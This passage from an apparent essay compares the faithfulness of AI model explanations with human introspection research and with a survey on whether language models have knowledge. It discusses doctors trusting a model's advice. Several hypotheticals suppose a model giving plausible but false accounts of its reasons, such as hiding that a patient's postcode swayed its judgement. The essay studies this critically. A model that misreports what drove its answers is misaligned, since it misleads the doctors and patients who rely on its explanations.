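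If the participants did notice, they knew what they had chosen and gave false explanations anyway, perhaps out of politeness. They would have misled their listeners about their reasons just as badly, but the remedy would be different, because a person who is playing along may stop if the experimenter asks whether anything seems wrong. The doctor could ask a model the same question before asking it to explain a diagnosis it never made.

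### Whether the experimenters asked about reasons or causes

In the most famous example in this literature, Nisbett and Wilson had 52 passers-by judge which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

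Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, replies that position was never the shoppers' reason for choosing the stockings. He uses "agential reason" for a consideration on which someone acts, and such a consideration can be false. The last pair's position may have made it seem smoother to a shopper, who then chose it because she thought it was smoother. She would be right about her reason even though she was wrong about the stockings. The position explains why she had that reason, but it isn't a "real" reason hidden behind the one she gave. Similarly, Sandis points out, BSE may be the reason for a cow's death, but nobody would call it the cow's reason for dying.

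This defence works only if position affected the choice by changing what people thought of the stockings. Sandis says that the evidence confirms this, but the stocking experiment recorded only people's choices and what they said afterwards. If people chose the last pair before judging it smoother, smoothness played no part in the choice, and Leite would call their explanation a rationalisation. An experimenter could test this by having people rate each pair's smoothness before choosing. If people rated the last pair no smoother than the others but still favoured it, smoothness would be a poor explanation.

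In another of Sandis's examples, Frank gives a job to Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. In fact Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise only because of a bias against women that he doesn't know he has. Sandis thinks that Frank can be perfectly aware of his reason, and that the distinction between that reason and the bias behind it matters morally and legally, for instance in deciding whether something counts as a hate crime. But a report of Frank's reason would leave out the bias, which Maureen would also want to know about. Similarly, if a patient's postcode leads a model to treat his chest pain as more serious, "I went by his chest pain" might be a true report of the model's reason, if it has reasons at all, but the doctor also needs to know that the postcode made the difference.

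Sandis accepts that people in the choice-blindness experiments made up reasons, but suggests that they may have had no reason for their original choice. If so, their mistake was to assume that they had a reason, rather than to be unaware of what it was. However, one participant's mention of a smile on a solemn face suggests that some people did have a reason.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint about how people interpret the stocking experiment, arguing that researchers have assumed introspection should reveal the causes of a decision process instead of the process itself, and have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people seconds or minutes after a judgement, and they say their studies don't rule out accurate reports in other conditions, for example if people were told to pay attention and then interrupted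 partway through. Their results are therefore a better comparison for a model's after-the-fact explanations than for its chain of thought.

They also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at predicting which facts would have an effect, so the choice may not have biased the results much. Even so, the error rates in these experiments are not a reliable estimate of the error rate for everyday explanations.

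### What the comparison supports

The human evidence lowers the standard that a model's explanations have to meet. If we dismissed all of them because some are plausible inventions, we would have to dismiss many human explanations too. But people's mistakes are no evidence that models are accurate, and a model's explanations lack some of what makes human ones useful.

People often explain themselves correctly because the theories they use are about people. Someone who dislikes a stranger because he hit her will correctly give that as the reason. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain themselves better than outsiders whose subculture has different theories. In their example, an 18-year-old would probably be right that a loud band had made her enjoy a party more, while a 40-year-old observer might not think of it. A model that explains itself with theories learned from human writing may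 be more like the 40-year-old. It doesn't share the bodies or upbringing of the people those theories describe, which may make its explanations less accurate.

People can also check their explanations of their own behaviour against facts that observers may not know. A man who says he enjoyed a party because of the guests knows whether his worst enemies were there. If a doctor has read the same patient profile as a model, the model has no such advantage in explaining its own judgement unless it can draw on its internal states.

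Familiarity with human error can also improve accuracy. If the doctor knows what mistakes a tired colleague is likely to make, she can ask about them, which makes her conclusion more accurate even if his explanation is no better.

Holding speakers to what they said is mostly a matter of accountability. A colleague who gives a doctor a false reason for a diagnosis may have to apologise, and the doctor may question his next diagnosis more closely, but this doesn't give the colleague better access to his reasons. Bibb Latané and John Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson discuss, found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. Participants kept denying that the others had influenced them, whether they were asked tactfully or bluntly. Accountability can improve accuracy indirectly, if it leads a doctor to keep better notes or stick to the reason he gave.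 But a hospital that simply agreed to answer for a model's explanations would give patients someone to complain to without making the explanations more accurate.

### Who thinks that language models know things

*Defining Knowledge* (2024) surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, about whether language models have knowledge. The questions covered both models at the time of publication and what is possible in theory.

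| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. About 53 of the respondents were philosophers, so 11 per cent is only about six people. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, so the respondents may not be typical of either profession. Developers have also replaced the models the respondents had in mind.

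Respondents also rated five definitions of knowledge. Philosophers most often accepted that knowledge is belief that comes from intellectual virtue, with 62 per cent agreeing. Among computer scientists, 57 per cent agreed with that definition, and the same share accepted justified true belief. The professions differed over whether true belief is enough by itself, with 52 per cent of computer scientists agreeing and 49 per cent of philosophers disagreeing. The paper suggests that such differences explain the disagreement about models. They may explain part of it, but two people who both think knowledge requires intellectual virtue can still disagree about whether a language model has any.

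Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, said that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistent beliefs. The paper concludes that it does know this if knowledge is justified true belief, because when the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model gave correct reasons and added that some mammals lay eggs.

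That second verdict treats a good explanation as the model's justification. But a model might call the platypus a mammal only because that claim was common in its training text, and still produce the same explanation when asked. Someone who thinks justification means being able to defend a claim may still count the answer as justified, but the explanation wouldn't show why the model gave it.

The survey also didn't ask whether models know their own reasons, which the chicken-sexers show to be a separate question.

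### Trust given and trust deserved

Experimenters can test how a model's reasons affect what people do by giving them its advice with and without the reasons and recording how often they follow it. People's opinions about what a model knows don't measure this. Experimenters need to count good and bad advice separately, because a reason might make people follow both more often.

In an invented example, doctors choose between two possible diagnoses for each of 100 patients, and a model suggests the right one for 80 of them. When they don't see the model's reasons, the doctors follow 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. They reject the other 10 wrong answers, so they make 70 correct diagnoses. When they see the reasons, they follow 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, and make 76 correct diagnoses.

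The doctors do better overall with the reasons only because the model is usually right. They haven't become better at spotting its mistakes, and they now follow 80 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 50 per cent. If they had followed the model every time, they would have made 80 correct diagnoses. If the model had been right about only 60 patients and the doctors had followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the reasons would have reduced their correct diagnoses from 65 to 62.

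Such a study measures how much people trust an explanation. It can't show how much trust the explanation deserves, because nobody has checked whether the stated reasons determined the model's answers. People could trust an explanation just because it is fluent, as in the research that Karnatak and colleagues cite.

To compare how much people trust an explanation with how much they should, experimenters would need cases where they already knew what decided the model's answer. They could then show doctors true and invented explanations of equally good diagnoses and see whether the doctors trusted the true ones more. A study that records only whether doctors follow the advice would count a doctor's accepting a correct diagnosis with a false explanation as a success, even if she later used that explanation to judge the next patient.
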